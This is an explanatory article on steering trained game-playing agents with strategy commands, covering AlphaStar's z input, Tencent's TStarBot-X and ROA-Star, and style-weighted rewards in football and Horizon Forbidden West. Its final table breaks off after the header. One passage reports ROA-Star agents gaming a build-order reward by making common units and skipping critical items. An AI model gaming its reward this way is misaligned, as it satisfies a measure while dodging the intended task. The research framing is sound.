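# Steering learned team play with strategy commands at run time

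## What it means to command a trained team

Strategy commands give people some control over game-playing programs that have learned by trial and error. These programs often play well in ways that nobody specified. A command is an extra input meant to change how the trained player plays, and a person or another program can set it while the player is in use. Most of the research uses video games because matches are easy to repeat and score.

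A five-a-side team in Google Research Football, a free football simulator, might train first against the game's built-in computer opponent and then against copies of itself, and win most of its matches. Before facing strong opponents, its manager might want it to sit deep in its own half, let them come forward, and break with a quick long pass after winning the ball. Human players would understand this from one sentence, but the simulated team has no way to receive the instruction. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar team that does accept such instructions and tests it on six tactics, including "Counter Attack".

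### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning trains a program on the consequences of its own actions. At each step the program receives a description of the situation, the state s, and chooses an action a. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in that state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network. In the football simulator, a full match lasts 3,000 steps and the program usually chooses from 19 actions, including eight directions of movement, three kinds of pass, a shot and a sliding tackle.

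The reward is a number that comes back after each step. Football has an obvious one, +1 for a goal and −1 for a goal conceded. Goals are rare at first, so researchers often add small payments for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where t counts steps, r is the reward, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Sun and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a goal 1,000 steps away is worth about 37% of a goal now. The program plays many matches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. In self-play the opponents are copies of the learner, current or older, and so the opposition gets harder as the learner improves.

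Reward and practice produce some team behaviour that nobody designed, which researchers call emergent. In *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) rewarded their benchmark teams only for goals and for advancing the ball. Against the built-in opponent, the defenders still learned to step forward together and leave the attackers offside. In separate self-play runs, one five-a-side team learned to score by distracting the opposing goalkeeper.

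The same process can narrow a team's play. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that in the eleven-a-side game, all the teams trained against the built-in opponent settled on the same pattern. Every player pushed up to catch the opponents offside, and then one charged at goal with the ball. The pattern persisted when the researchers then trained against a pool of earlier teams that still included the built-in opponent. A replay shows both sides standing in each other's penalty area with nobody defending.

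### Why "play on the counter" is hard to specify

The manager could try changing the reward, but someone must then decide which event to reward. A bonus for standing deep produces a team that stands deep, whether or not it ever breaks forward. A bonus for long passes after an interception also rewards aimless clearances, and a team could collect more of it by giving the ball away first. A counter-attack depends on how several things relate over many steps: the shape of the defence, the moment of recovery, the space behind the opponents and the speed of the pass into it. Sun and colleagues conclude that instructions of this kind lack clear rules a program could use to judge success. In the eleven-a-side study, Song and colleagues call tuning rewards towards a sophisticated football strategy "extremely hard and computationally expensive".

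The simulator includes a practice drill called "counterattack", but it starts with four attackers already upfield, and in Song and colleagues' version it ends as soon as the other side gets the ball. A high success rate there shows that a team can finish a counterattack, but not whether it would choose to defend deep and wait for the chance to launch one.

The other usual remedy is to record expert demonstrations of the desired style and train the network to copy them. Here an expert would have to control four outfield players at once in this particular simulator, over enough matches to cover the situations that arise. Sun and colleagues note that expert data and human judging both take a great deal of labour, and that researchers have used them mostly in simpler settings. For the eleven-a-side game, there are recordings of the program that won a public competition in 2020, but these may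 be of little use to a manager who wants a different style of play.

### A policy with a second input

A strategy-conditioned policy takes a command c as well as the state:

- ordinary policy: π(a|s)
- strategy-conditioned policy: π(a|s, c)

Suppose a defender has just won the ball outside his own penalty area. The ordinary policy has one set of probabilities for that moment and might give the long pass 10%. With every player in the same place, the conditioned policy might give it 60% under a counter-attacking command and 5% under a command for patient short passing. These figures are invented. The command reaches the network as numbers, called the strategy code. The network that turns this code into runs and passes is the executor, and the strategies it can carry out on command are its repertoire.

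Training has to change too. In the formulation that Sun and colleagues use, a program draws the command c from a chosen distribution, and the reward can depend on c. Training then maximises E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, c) ], averaged over commands as well as matches. The hope is that the network practises many ways of playing and learns which command goes with each. But a network can accept c and still produce the same action probabilities for every value of it, so having c as an input doesn't prove that the command controls how the team plays.

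Without such an input, a new style usually means a new team. Song and colleagues released several teams, each with its own training history. In one of their five-a-side teams, three players stay back and the fourth waits upfield for the long ball, which is close to what the manager wants. It began as an exploiter, a team trained to find the weaknesses of one particular rival, and the researchers developed it further because it had learned to pass well. They warn that the procedure involved a lot of hand-tuning and cherry-picking, and that others may be unable to reproduce it. A single five-a-side run of 100 million steps took them about eight hours, and self-play needs many runs. *SLICR* (2026) also uses separately trained teams for defending deep, defending in midfield and pressing.

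Each of these teams has a fixed style of play. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) had four of the released eleven-a-side teams play against themselves. The most patient team completed 116 passes a match, while the pressing team completed 6. A manager with both teams could switch between them but could not ask for a style in between.

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, argue for choosing an agent's style at run time. They observe that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to yield one near-optimal way of doing a task, while users often care how the task is done and may not know their preference in advance. Their example is a cleaning robot that should be quiet when the baby is asleep and quick when guests are coming. They compare a style to an adverb, which modifies a verb without replacing it. Their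 agents for two commercial video games, a racing game and an adventure game, use one network per game and accept style settings, including intermediate strengths. Some styles reduce performance, as when a racing agent that spares its tyres laps more slowly.

A team that accepts commands at run time may not have been trained with commands that change during a match. Capobianco and colleagues keep the style fixed within each training episode, and Sun and colleagues draw a new one only before each match. Their networks can still take a different command at half-time, because the command c is just another input.

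A team with no command input can still be steered to some extent. Poupart and colleagues computed a fixed vector from a batch of matches scored for completed passes, then added it to the internal activity of the pressing team's network. This raised completed passes from 6 a match to about 30 without changing the network's weights. Results varied widely from match to match, and 30 is still far below 116. Each new objective also needs its own vector, so the method is closer to a small, removable retraining than to a set of ready-made commands.

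### Who gives the command

The executor network receives numbers, and its behavior doesn't depend on who or what chose them. In the work of Capobianco and colleagues, the user chooses them. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) leave the choice to a program that keeps statistics on which commands have won against which kinds of opponent and updates its choice during the game. Sun and colleagues let a person write a sentence, which a small language model turns into settings.

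With this arrangement, a failure can have several causes. If the football team ignores the manager, the language model may have mistranslated the sentence, or the executor may have received the right numbers and failed to act on them. The team can also execute a command perfectly and still do badly because the command was a bad idea against that opponent.

### Where the strategy input comes from

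Somebody, or some process, has to give the values of c a meaning. Researchers have used four sources.

- Statistics of human games. A program summarises what a person did in a recorded game, and the summary serves as the command. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, has an input of this kind, the statistic z.
- Designed style rewards. People choose some kinds of behaviour, such as passing or keeping a deep formation, and write a small reward for each. The command sets how much each counts. The football team of Sun and colleagues works this way.
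- Commands with a pass-or-fail criterion. Leenders and colleagues define 16 commands and a test for each. HEAVY, for instance, succeeds if the player produces at least three new military units before a deadline and at least 75% of them are of the heavy type.
- Codes the agent learns. No person assigns the meanings; they arise in training. Leenders and colleagues cite FeUdal Networks, a design from 2017 in which one part of the agent sets goals for another as directions in a learned mathematical space. As they point out, such a goal has no readable criterion attached.

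These sources require different work from the manager. The first needs recorded games in which people counter-attacked, and the second needs a way to build a counter-attack out of simpler tendencies. A pass-or-fail criterion requires someone to define success, which is the old difficulty, although a rough test may be good enough. Learned codes need no such definition, but the manager has to try each code and watch what the team does.

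### The games

Three of the four games that recur in this research are real-time strategy games. Both sides act at once, gathering resources, putting up buildings and training units in order to destroy the opponent.

StarCraft II is a commercial game with a large professional scene and many recorded matches. Its players talk about strategy largely in terms of the build order, the sequence in which they construct buildings and units in the opening minutes. An early choice between more workers and more soldiers limits what a player can do later, so a build order compactly describes a plan.

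MicroRTS is a minimal real-time strategy game made for research. Leenders and colleagues play it on a 16 by 16 grid. Workers gather resources and build bases and barracks, and the barracks produce light, ranged and heavy soldiers. Light units generally beat ranged ones, ranged beat heavy, and heavy beat light. An annual competition supplies opponents.

Facebook's AI researchers used MiniRTS, another small research game, to study orders in plain English. They recorded matches in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out, so the game comes with examples of commands and the actions people took to follow them.

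*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source, physics-based 3D simulator of the same name. In the five-a-side version, the learned policy controls four outfield players and the game's own program controls the goalkeeper. The rules include offside, corners and red cards. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) explains that researchers can treat the team as one agent or have each player make its own decisions.

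### What a buyer would ask

Someone thinking of buying a commandable team would want to know three things about it.

A high success rate does not show that a command changes play. In MicroRTS, the command OFFENSE, which tells the army to go forward, met its criterion about 79% of the time by the end of training. But when Leenders and colleagues ran games from the same position with and without the command, the army advanced no further with it. The same test showed that the command HEAVY did change play, since every new soldier was heavy with the command and none were without it.

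The results from Sun and colleagues only partly show that a command changes play in the way people mean it. When told to counter-attack, their team defended deeper, left more space between its defenders and forwards, and drew more matches. These changes fit counter-attacking, but a team that only defends would also sit deep and draw, and the manager asked for quick breaks. The researchers illustrate one such break, a long pass straight after an interception. A buyer would want to know how often these breaks happen, and whether they happen less under other commands.

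A manager can only ask for what the settings can express. The same team has settings for ten kinds of behaviour, including passing, shooting, spacing and how far forward the formation stands, but none of them distinguishes left from right. A manager who notices that the opposing right back is slow can't tell the team to direct every break down that side, even if it obeys all its settings faithfully.

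## Taking commands from recorded human games

A program can extract build orders from the many StarCraft II games that people have recorded, and AlphaStar gets its strategy input, the statistic z, in this way. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that z holds two records of what one player did in one finished game:

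- the build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in sequence;
- the cumulative statistics, which list the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game.

AlphaStar's policy is π(a|s, z), so z takes the place of the command c. In the master's thesis *AlphaStar*, Choi (2020) describes z as a general strategy extracted from one recording, and says one could treat it as part of the agent's first observation. A command to AlphaStar therefore amounts to "play the way this person played in that game", and the agent receives it at the start of the game.

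### Imitating people with z in view

AlphaStar began by copying people. The researchers took 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% and trained one network for each of the game's three races, the Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units and buildings. At each step the network received the situation and the z of that same game, and it had to predict the human's next action. The training penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p:

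KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

When p assigns probability 1 to the action the human took, this reduces to −log π(a|s, z). The penalty is about 0.69 if the network gave that action a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

The network can lower this penalty by using z, because z contains information about what the human was going to do. Suppose a Protoss player has put up the usual first buildings and can now add either a Stargate, which makes flying units, or a Robotics Facility, which leads to a different army. The game so far looks the same whichever building the player is about to choose. Without z, the network can only split its probability according to how often people chose each building, but z lets it put nearly all the probability on the right one. Imitation thus teaches the network to follow z without any reward for obedience. One drawback is that z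 describes a whole finished game, so it also reflects things the player didn't control, such as whether the opponent let the game last long enough for expensive units.

The researchers set z to zero 10% of the time, so the network had to predict from the situation alone and also learned to play without commands. They finished this stage by training it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players, which raised its win rate against the Elite bot, one of the game's built-in opponents, from 87% to 96% in Protoss against Protoss. On Battle.net, the game's official online service, the imitating agents were already better than 84% of ranked human players.

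### Rewarding the agent for keeping to z

The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The agents played in a league, a growing pool of current and past agents that included exploiters. Reinforcement learning on wins alone tends to discard strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. When it builds aircraft and handles them badly, it does worse than usual, so training steers it away from aircraft long before it could learn to fly them well. DeepMind's own account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes a vicious circle in which the agent neglects a valid strategy, the strategy then looks weaker, and the agent neglects it further.

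Human data entered this stage in two ways. First, a KL penalty applied whenever the agent's action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network. Since that network responds to z, staying close to it should preserve some of that response. Second, the agent earned adherence rewards, which the paper calls pseudo-rewards, for following a given z. For the main agents, this z was drawn at random from the human data. Edit distance measured how closely the agent followed the build order, and Hamming distance measured how closely it matched the cumulative statistics.

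Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. The first line below shows the first eight items of a real Protoss build order from *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues. The second line is invented.

- Commanded: Gateway, Assimilator, Assimilator, Gateway, Cybernetics Core, Adept, Adept, Stargate
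- Built: Gateway, Assimilator, Gateway, Cybernetics Core, Adept, Adept, Stalker, Stargate

Inserting the missing Assimilator and deleting the Stalker turns the second line into the first, so the distance is 2. Edit distance penalizes a small early mistake less than a position-by-position comparison, which would find four mismatches here because leaving out one early building shifts the items after it.

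Hamming distance counts the places where two lists of equal length differ. It suits the cumulative statistics, which one can write as a long row of ones and zeros:

| | Adept | Stalker | Void Ray | Oracle | Dark Templar | Immortal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human's game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's game | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the human built a Void Ray and only the agent built an Immortal, so the distance is 2. This kind of list doesn't record how many of each unit were built, or when. Both examples add 1 to the distance for every difference; a supplement to the paper gives the exact amounts AlphaStar uses.

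Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%, so about three-quarters of the time, the only deterrents to abandoning the commanded build order were the KL penalty and the risk of a worse result in the game.

Training also needs value functions, which predict future reward, so that it can strengthen actions that turn out better than predicted. AlphaStar has one value function for winning and a separate one for each pseudo-reward, so the same action can count as good for the build order and bad for winning. The full training loss is a weighted sum of the terms for winning, the terms for following z, the KL penalty and a standard term that keeps the agent's choices from becoming too predictable.

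### How much the human data helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much human data contributed by adding its uses one at a time and rating each version on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. These runs were smaller, with one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters. Each rating is based on 11,000 games.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
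| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the statistic z | 1,540 |

On this scale the built-in Elite bot rates 603. Training the imitating network further, with winning as the only goal, raised its rating by just 84 points. Keeping the agent close to human play throughout this training produced a larger gain. The statistic z added a further 140 points, which by the paper's formula means winning roughly six games in ten against the version without z.

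That is good evidence that z improved training, but it isn't evidence that the agent follows z, because the ratings measure only wins. An agent could gain 140 points because z made it play a wider range of openings during training, even if z had little effect on its play afterwards.

The paper comes closest to having a person choose a command with its 17 validation agents. The researchers picked 17 interesting values of z by hand, including a cannon rush (a very early attack with defensive towers built near the enemy) and early flying units, and trained one agent on each with z held fixed. These agents stayed out of the league and served as unfamiliar opponents. As league training went on, the main agents beat more of the 17 in a majority of 160 games. The validation agents suggest that someone can pick a strategy through z and get an opponent that plays it. But each one needed its own training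 run, and the paper gives no figure for how closely any of them followed its z.

### Playing people without a command

DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net under anonymous accounts, and the final agents reached Grandmaster level with all three races, placing them above 99.8% of ranked players. The agents used the unconditional policy in these games, and DeepMind confirms that the network "was not conditioned on any specific opening moves". DeepMind says z was meant to help preserve high-level strategies during training. The paper reports no trial in which a person set z and observed what the agent did.

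If someone had tried, they could have used z to specify a fair amount about production, such as a cannon rush, Dark Templar (soldiers that are invisible to most enemies), or an early second base. The practical way to do this would have been to find a recorded game with the right opening and use its z.

They could have specified much less about fighting. Two players can make the same 20 things in the same order and have the same cumulative statistics, even if one attacks in the fourth minute while the other waits at home. So z can't express the football manager's wish to defend deep and counterattack. It also can't express a condition such as "make anti-aircraft units if the enemy builds a fleet", or specify numbers beyond what fits into the first 20 items.

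Human recordings also limit which strategies z can specify. In *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, which describes a small-scale reimplementation, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) object that AlphaStar relies so heavily on human data that it is more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. The professional player Diego Schwimer, in a comment that DeepMind published, instead credited AlphaStar with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". Both could be right, since an agent can start with a familiar opening and then play it in a way no human would. But Liu and colleagues' point matters more for someone choosing commands, because every z drawn from the data describes a game that somebody has already played.

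Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that using the method elsewhere would require many human demonstrations to imitate and knowledge of the new domain, since they relied on knowledge of StarCraft to choose what z should record. For football, someone would have to decide which match statistics capture a style of play, and football has no obvious counterpart to the build order.

### TStarBot-X and the fading of z

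In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt much of AlphaStar with fewer computers and looked at whether the agent still followed z. They trained it to play Zerg against Zerg on one map, starting from 309,571 recorded games. Their z also included the position of each item in the build order. After imitation, the agent beat the Elite bot 90% of the time, both with z at zero and with z drawn at random from 174 strong human games, so following a recorded plan evidently didn't make it weaker against an opponent of that standard.

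The edit distance between the agent's build orders and the commanded ones fell during imitation but rose again during reinforcement learning. It rose even though Han and colleagues had kept AlphaStar's build-order reward, active 25% of the time, and a penalty for departing from the imitation policy in the first four minutes of each game. They report that by the end of training, giving the main agent a different human z did not change its strategies much. This is conditioning neglect, in which a trained policy partly or wholly ignores its strategy input.

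The agent could still play in different ways. With z set to zero, it made large numbers of Hydralisks, which can shoot at aircraft, when the opponent used flying Mutalisks. Against Lurkers, which attack from underground, it made more Overseers to detect them. It chose its strategy in response to the opponent, and z had little effect on the choice. This is a reasonable way to win, but it would make the agent hard to command.

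As a remedy, Han and colleagues also tried leaving all the rewards for following z on throughout a two-day run. The edit distance stayed roughly level, but the agent improved much more slowly, with low win rates against its own earlier versions and the built-in bots, so they went back to the 25% setting. The run was short and used a simpler way of picking opponents, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the constant rewards slow learning. It does suggest that AlphaStar's 25% was a compromise between following human plans and learning to win.

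When they needed agents that would reliably play a certain way, they made six copies of the imitating network instead of relying on z alone. They trained each copy further on games that featured one unit or strategy, such as Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. These copies became the starting points for a new kind of exploiter. The main agent lost only one of its games against three ranked human players, and z was zero in all of them.

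It isn't known whether the same thing happened to AlphaStar. Han and colleagues raised the question and examined the games that DeepMind had released. In Zerg against Zerg, the only units AlphaStar made were Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. But AlphaStar played those games without a z, so they can't show whether a command would have changed its preferred strategy. DeepMind also trained on far more games, with all three races. Han and colleagues suspect that Zerg against Zerg rewards variety less than other match-ups do.

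### ROA-Star and the commands an agent cannot carry out

For ROA-Star, a later Tencent agent that plays Protoss, Huang and colleagues extracted z from 120,938 recorded games, grouped the results by the edit distance between build orders, and drew equally from each group. This gave them 193 values of z, covering unusual plans as well as popular ones. During training, they kept running averages of the main agent's win rate with each z and of the edit distance between the commanded build order and the one it actually built, which they call the execution deviation. They needed both because the win rate alone doesn't distinguish a losing command that was a poor idea from one the agent never managed to carry out, such as a Dark Templar attack it failed to build toward.

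The records determine what the exploiters practise. Huang and colleagues argue that AlphaStar's exploiters, which play without any z, gradually lose the ability to find weaknesses as the main agent gets stronger. They therefore gave most of ROA-Star's exploiters a fixed z to work on:

- Exploitative exploiters start as copies of the current main agent and take a z from the 10% with the highest win rates. They refine a plan that already works.
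- Explorative exploiters start from the imitating network and take a z from the 15% with the highest execution deviation. They practise plans the main agent has failed to carry out.

For the second group, the researchers had to replace AlphaStar's build-order reward because agents found it easy to cheat. An agent could collect most of the reward by making the common soldiers on the list and skipping the items that mattered. For example, one build order in the paper has 20 items, including a Dark Shrine and two Dark Templar, which are invisible attackers that require the Shrine. An agent that made three more Stalkers instead would have an edit distance of only 3 out of 20, but it would have no invisible attack.

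The replacement gives reward for each correct item in order and stops at the first mistake, so the agent gets no reward for anything after a skipped Dark Shrine. A second training term is the negative logarithm of the probability of the action that builds the item the agent got wrong, the same kind of penalty as in imitation learning. This term applies only to production decisions, to avoid changing how the agent handles units in battle.

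Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on six build orders with high execution deviation, training for 400 million steps each time. They measured how often the agent made the last item correctly, given that it had made all the earlier ones. This rate was 0 for all six orders with AlphaStar's rewards, while with the new method it ranged from 0.50 for the Dark Templar order to 0.80 for one built around Adepts. Completing the entire order is harder, since an agent that got each of the first 19 items right 95% of the time and the last one 69% of the time would finish the whole list in only about a quarter of its games. The comparison also puts AlphaStar's reward at a disadvantage, because that reward never required an exact sequence. Even so, it shows that an agent can learn many recorded plans that it appears unable to follow, if the reward gives enough weight to the critical items.

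The exploiters also improved the main agent. In five-day runs, the main agent's lowest win rate against any rival main agent in the comparison was 6% with AlphaStar's exploiters, 12% when exploiters practised randomly chosen values of z, and 21% when the two records determined which values they practised.

However, the precise build orders came from exploiters that each practised a single z. The main agent has to handle all 193 z's, and Huang and colleagues trained it with the old edit-distance reward. They warn that its play may not match the z it is given. The main agent received no z when it played three leading professionals over 20 games each, and it won at least half its games against each.

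They did set z on finished agents in one experiment, which tested scouting. Both sides drew values at random from the menu for 2,000 games to make the play more varied. They did not report how closely the agents followed these commands. When they wanted opponents with a particular strategy, such as an attack with Void Rays, they trained a new agent on only the z for that strategy, as DeepMind had done for its validation agents.

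## Writing a reward for each playing style

A designer without suitable recordings can write a reward for each style and let the agent practise earning it. The designer's work is then to decide which behaviour to reward and by how much.

### The recipe

The reward has a fixed part for the task and an adjustable part for the styles. Capobianco and colleagues write it as

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + Σ θᵢ rᵢ(s, a),

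where rᵢ is the reward for style i and θᵢ is its weight. The weights are the style parameters, and the whole list of them, θ, serves as the command c. As with other commands, a program draws θ before each training match and the network receives it as an input. The same θ sets the rewards for that match. After training, the user sets θ, and nobody needs to compute the rewards any more.

The network needs θ as an input because a short pass may earn a large reward in one match and none in the next. Without θ, it could not distinguish the two matches, and the best policy it could learn would be a compromise between them. The value function needs θ for the same reason.

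Suppose a football manager has two styles to set, passing and staying deep. A goal is worth 1, each completed pass adds 0.01 times the passing weight, and each step with the defence in its own half adds 0.001 times the deep weight. For the next 100 steps the team has three plans, with invented figures:

| Plan | Expected goals, for minus against | Passes | Steps spent deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack directly | 0.05 | 2 | 20 |
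| Build up patiently | 0.03 | 8 | 40 |
| Sit back | −0.01 | 3 | 100 |

Leaving out discounting, the total reward for each plan depends on the command:

| Command (passing, deep) | Attack directly | Build up patiently | Sit back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | **0.050** | 0.030 | −0.010 |
| (0.2, 0) | **0.054** | 0.046 | −0.004 |
| (1, 0) | 0.070 | **0.110** | 0.020 |
| (0, 1) | 0.070 | 0.070 | **0.090** |
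| (1, 1) | 0.090 | **0.150** | 0.120 |

A passing weight of 0.2 changes nothing, because the extra reward for passing doesn't make up for the lost chances of scoring. Once the weight exceeds one third, patient play becomes the better plan, and the team gives up 0.02 expected goals in each such spell. With both weights at 1, the team builds up patiently and spends 40 steps deep, compared with 100 if the manager asked only for depth. Real teams have many more than three plans, so their play can change more gradually as the weights change.

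### One network in place of seven

An early version of this recipe came from the game company Ubisoft, where designers wanted automatic players to test games in the different ways customers play. *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022; first presented in 2021) describes a network that was trained to control a team of three heroes in a small turn-based shooting game. The command contained seven reward weights, including those for stabbing an enemy, taking damage, the distance between the heroes, and winning. Before each game, a program drew every weight at random from its range.

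They compared this agent with seven specialist networks, each trained on one fixed set of reward weights. Each training run took 15 hours on a single computer, so the seven specialists needed 105 hours. The configurable agent won more often than the specialists in some styles and less often in others. When told to keep the heroes close together, it won 72% of its games, while the specialist for that style won 44%. When told to prefer the rifle over the knife, it won 67%, while the specialist won 77%.

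The specialist in staying close earned reward for closeness at the end of every turn, and it often let games run to the ten-turn limit and end in a draw. The configurable agent had also trained with weights that made winning more important, which may have taught it to finish games. But it kept its heroes farther apart, at an average distance of 4.8 cells compared with the specialist's 3.0, so some of its extra wins may have come from following the instruction to stay close less strictly.

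Training one agent per style is still reasonable when there are only a few styles. *Stack more levels* (2026) trains three Mario players, a runner, a killer and a collector. All three are rewarded for getting through the level, and each also has its own style reward. A user can choose among the three but cannot set the runner to pick up some of the coins.

### Ten settings for a football team

Sun and colleagues' football team has ten style parameters. Eight can take any value from 0 to 1, and the other two turn particular kinds of shot or movement on or off.

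| Parameter | What the reward encourages |
|---|---|
| Win | Winning the match |
| Goal | Scoring |
| Lose Goal | Not conceding |
| Hold Ball | Keeping the ball |
| Get Possession | Having possession |
| Formation | Taking up a target formation, further forward at higher values |
| Spacing | Keeping a target distance between players |
| Pass | Making effective passes |
| Shot Type (on/off) | Shooting from the goal area or the penalty area |
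| Move Type (on/off) | Running, dribbling or sprinting |

Every player on the team receives each reward, whoever made the pass or scored the goal. Winning is also one of the adjustable rewards, so this design has no fixed task reward, and a manager can reduce the team's emphasis on winning as easily as its emphasis on passing.

### Deciding which styles to practise

Ten parameters allow an enormous number of combinations, and many of them produce muddled play. Sun and colleagues therefore don't draw all values equally often. Their method, prioritised style sampling, favours settings under which the network acts decisively. It measures decisiveness by entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly prefers a few:

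H(ωᵢ) = E[ −Σₐ π(a|s, ω) log π(a|s, ω) ].

Here ω is the list of style parameters, which they write in place of θ. The average runs over match situations and over the values of the other nine parameters. The probability of drawing a particular value of parameter i is then

P(ωᵢ) = exp(H_max − H(ωᵢ)) / ∫ exp(H_max − H(ωᵢ)) dωᵢ,

where H_max is the highest entropy found for any value of that parameter. In practice the program divides the range into small intervals and adds them up.

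Suppose Spacing had only three values, with entropies of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. The exponentials are 1, 1.65 and 2.72, so the program would draw the three values about 19%, 31% and 51% of the time. H_max cancels out of the fraction, so only the differences in entropy matter.

The idea is that falling entropy signals that the network is learning a definite way to play. But entropy doesn't show whether that style is right or whether it differs from the others. A network that played in the same decisive way at every setting would have low entropy throughout. The method also gives less practice to settings where the network is still undecided, which could include styles that are slow to learn. Sun and colleagues observed that the method drew high values of Goal, Lose Goal and Formation more often, which they describe as a preference for styles that matter for winning.

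They compared it with uniform sampling, where every value is equally likely, and with an older method called LSDR, which favours settings that already earn high reward.

| Measure | Uniform | LSDR | Prioritised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (higher is better) | 1.81 | 1.87 | 3.50 |
| Maximum utility loss (lower is better) | 4.13 | 4.08 | 2.44 |
| Elo rating with random styles | 1029 | 1048 | 1142 |

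Expected utility is the average total reward across styles, with each style scored by its own weights. Maximum utility loss is the most a team falls short of a strong reference team at any setting. The researchers used their own fully trained model as the reference. The Elo ratings come from matches in which both sides played with randomly drawn styles. A lead of 113 points over uniform sampling corresponds to an expected score of about 0.66 per match, with a draw counting as half.

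These gains are large, but none of the three measures separates obedience from skill at football. A team that got better at football would score more goals and concede fewer under almost every setting, and its expected utility would rise even if its style hardly changed.

### Turning one setting at a time

Sun and colleagues got more direct evidence by varying four of the eight continuous parameters one at a time and measuring the statistic that matched each. They held the other parameters at baseline, stepped the chosen one through 20 values spaced 0.05 apart, and played 1,000 matches at each value against the same opponent network, which used random styles. Each statistic changed smoothly and almost linearly. The team trained with prioritised sampling covered a wider range than the teams trained with the other two methods.

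A nearly linear response is useful to a manager because a setting halfway between two known ones should produce play roughly halfway between them. The recipe doesn't guarantee such a response, and in the worked example the team switched abruptly from one plan to another.

The researchers also tested each parameter at its extremes, with the other continuous parameters set to 0.5 and the other on/off parameters switched on. They again played 1,000 matches per setting.

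| Parameter | Statistic | At 0 | At 1 | Win rate at 0 | Win rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Goals scored | 1.39 | 3.55 | 34% | 59% |
| Lose Goal | Goals conceded | 10.91 | 1.02 | 22% | 54% |
| Hold Ball | Share of time holding the ball | 0.25 | 0.34 | 48% | 47% |
| Pass | Passes | 131 | 150 | 50% | 47% |
| Spacing | Distance between players | 0.29 | 0.43 | 50% | 33% |
| Formation | Goals conceded | 1.14 | 8.51 | 28% | 31% |
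| Win | Win rate | – | – | 53% | 57% |

Some parameters affect play much more than others. Lose Goal changes the number of goals conceded tenfold, while Pass raises the number of passes by only 14%. Win has little effect on winning, presumably because the rewards for scoring and not conceding still encourage the team to win. With Get Possession at 1 rather than 0, the team held the ball more but won it back slightly less often, since a team that keeps the ball has fewer chances to win it back.

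The settings also affect one another's statistics. Setting Spacing to 0 produced the most passes, 163 a match, because players who stand close together find it easier to pass. A manager who wants more passing may therefore do better to adjust Spacing than Pass. The team won about half its matches under many of the other settings but only about 30% at either extreme of Formation. It conceded more than eight goals a match when it stood far forward and scored only 1.26 a match when it stayed deep.

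### Eighteen ways to fight a machine

Capobianco and colleagues at Sony applied the recipe to Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like machines. Their work is the most thorough study of how to train many styles into one network, though it doesn't test team play because the agent controls only one character. Of the 18 style rewards, one is for melee (fighting at close range with a spear), one is for traps, six are for particular weapons, seven are for putting a machine into a state such as burning or brittle from freezing, and three are for removing particular kinds of parts.

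The task reward stays the same under every command. It rewards damage to the machine and heavily penalizes Aloy for dying or leaving the combat area. Some of the style rewards needed careful construction. The one for traps rewards trap damage and luring the machine into a trap, and it penalizes Aloy for standing too near one.

The designers also had to choose a range for each weight. The weight for damage with the Skykiller, an explosive spike thrower, goes up to 0.3, while the one for the Icestorm Boltblaster goes up to 30. The agent already does about three-quarters of its damage with the Skykiller when no style is active, so it needs little encouragement to use it. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues had already called the choice of ranges a weakness of their approach, because it depends on expert knowledge of the game.

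In 87% of training battles, the program picked one style at random, drew its weight from the full range and set the other 17 weights to zero. In another 10% it drew all 18 weights independently, and in the remaining 3% it set them all to zero. A training run took about three days.

The main test covered 20 commands: the 18 styles, no style, and a negative weight that discouraged the Skykiller. Five separately trained agents each fought 19 kinds of machine in three places, ten times per command, for a total of 57,000 battles. The researchers set the active weight to about 95% of its limit. For most styles, the style score is the share of all damage that Aloy inflicts in the requested way. For part removal, it is the share of the relevant parts that she removes.

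| Styles | Style score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
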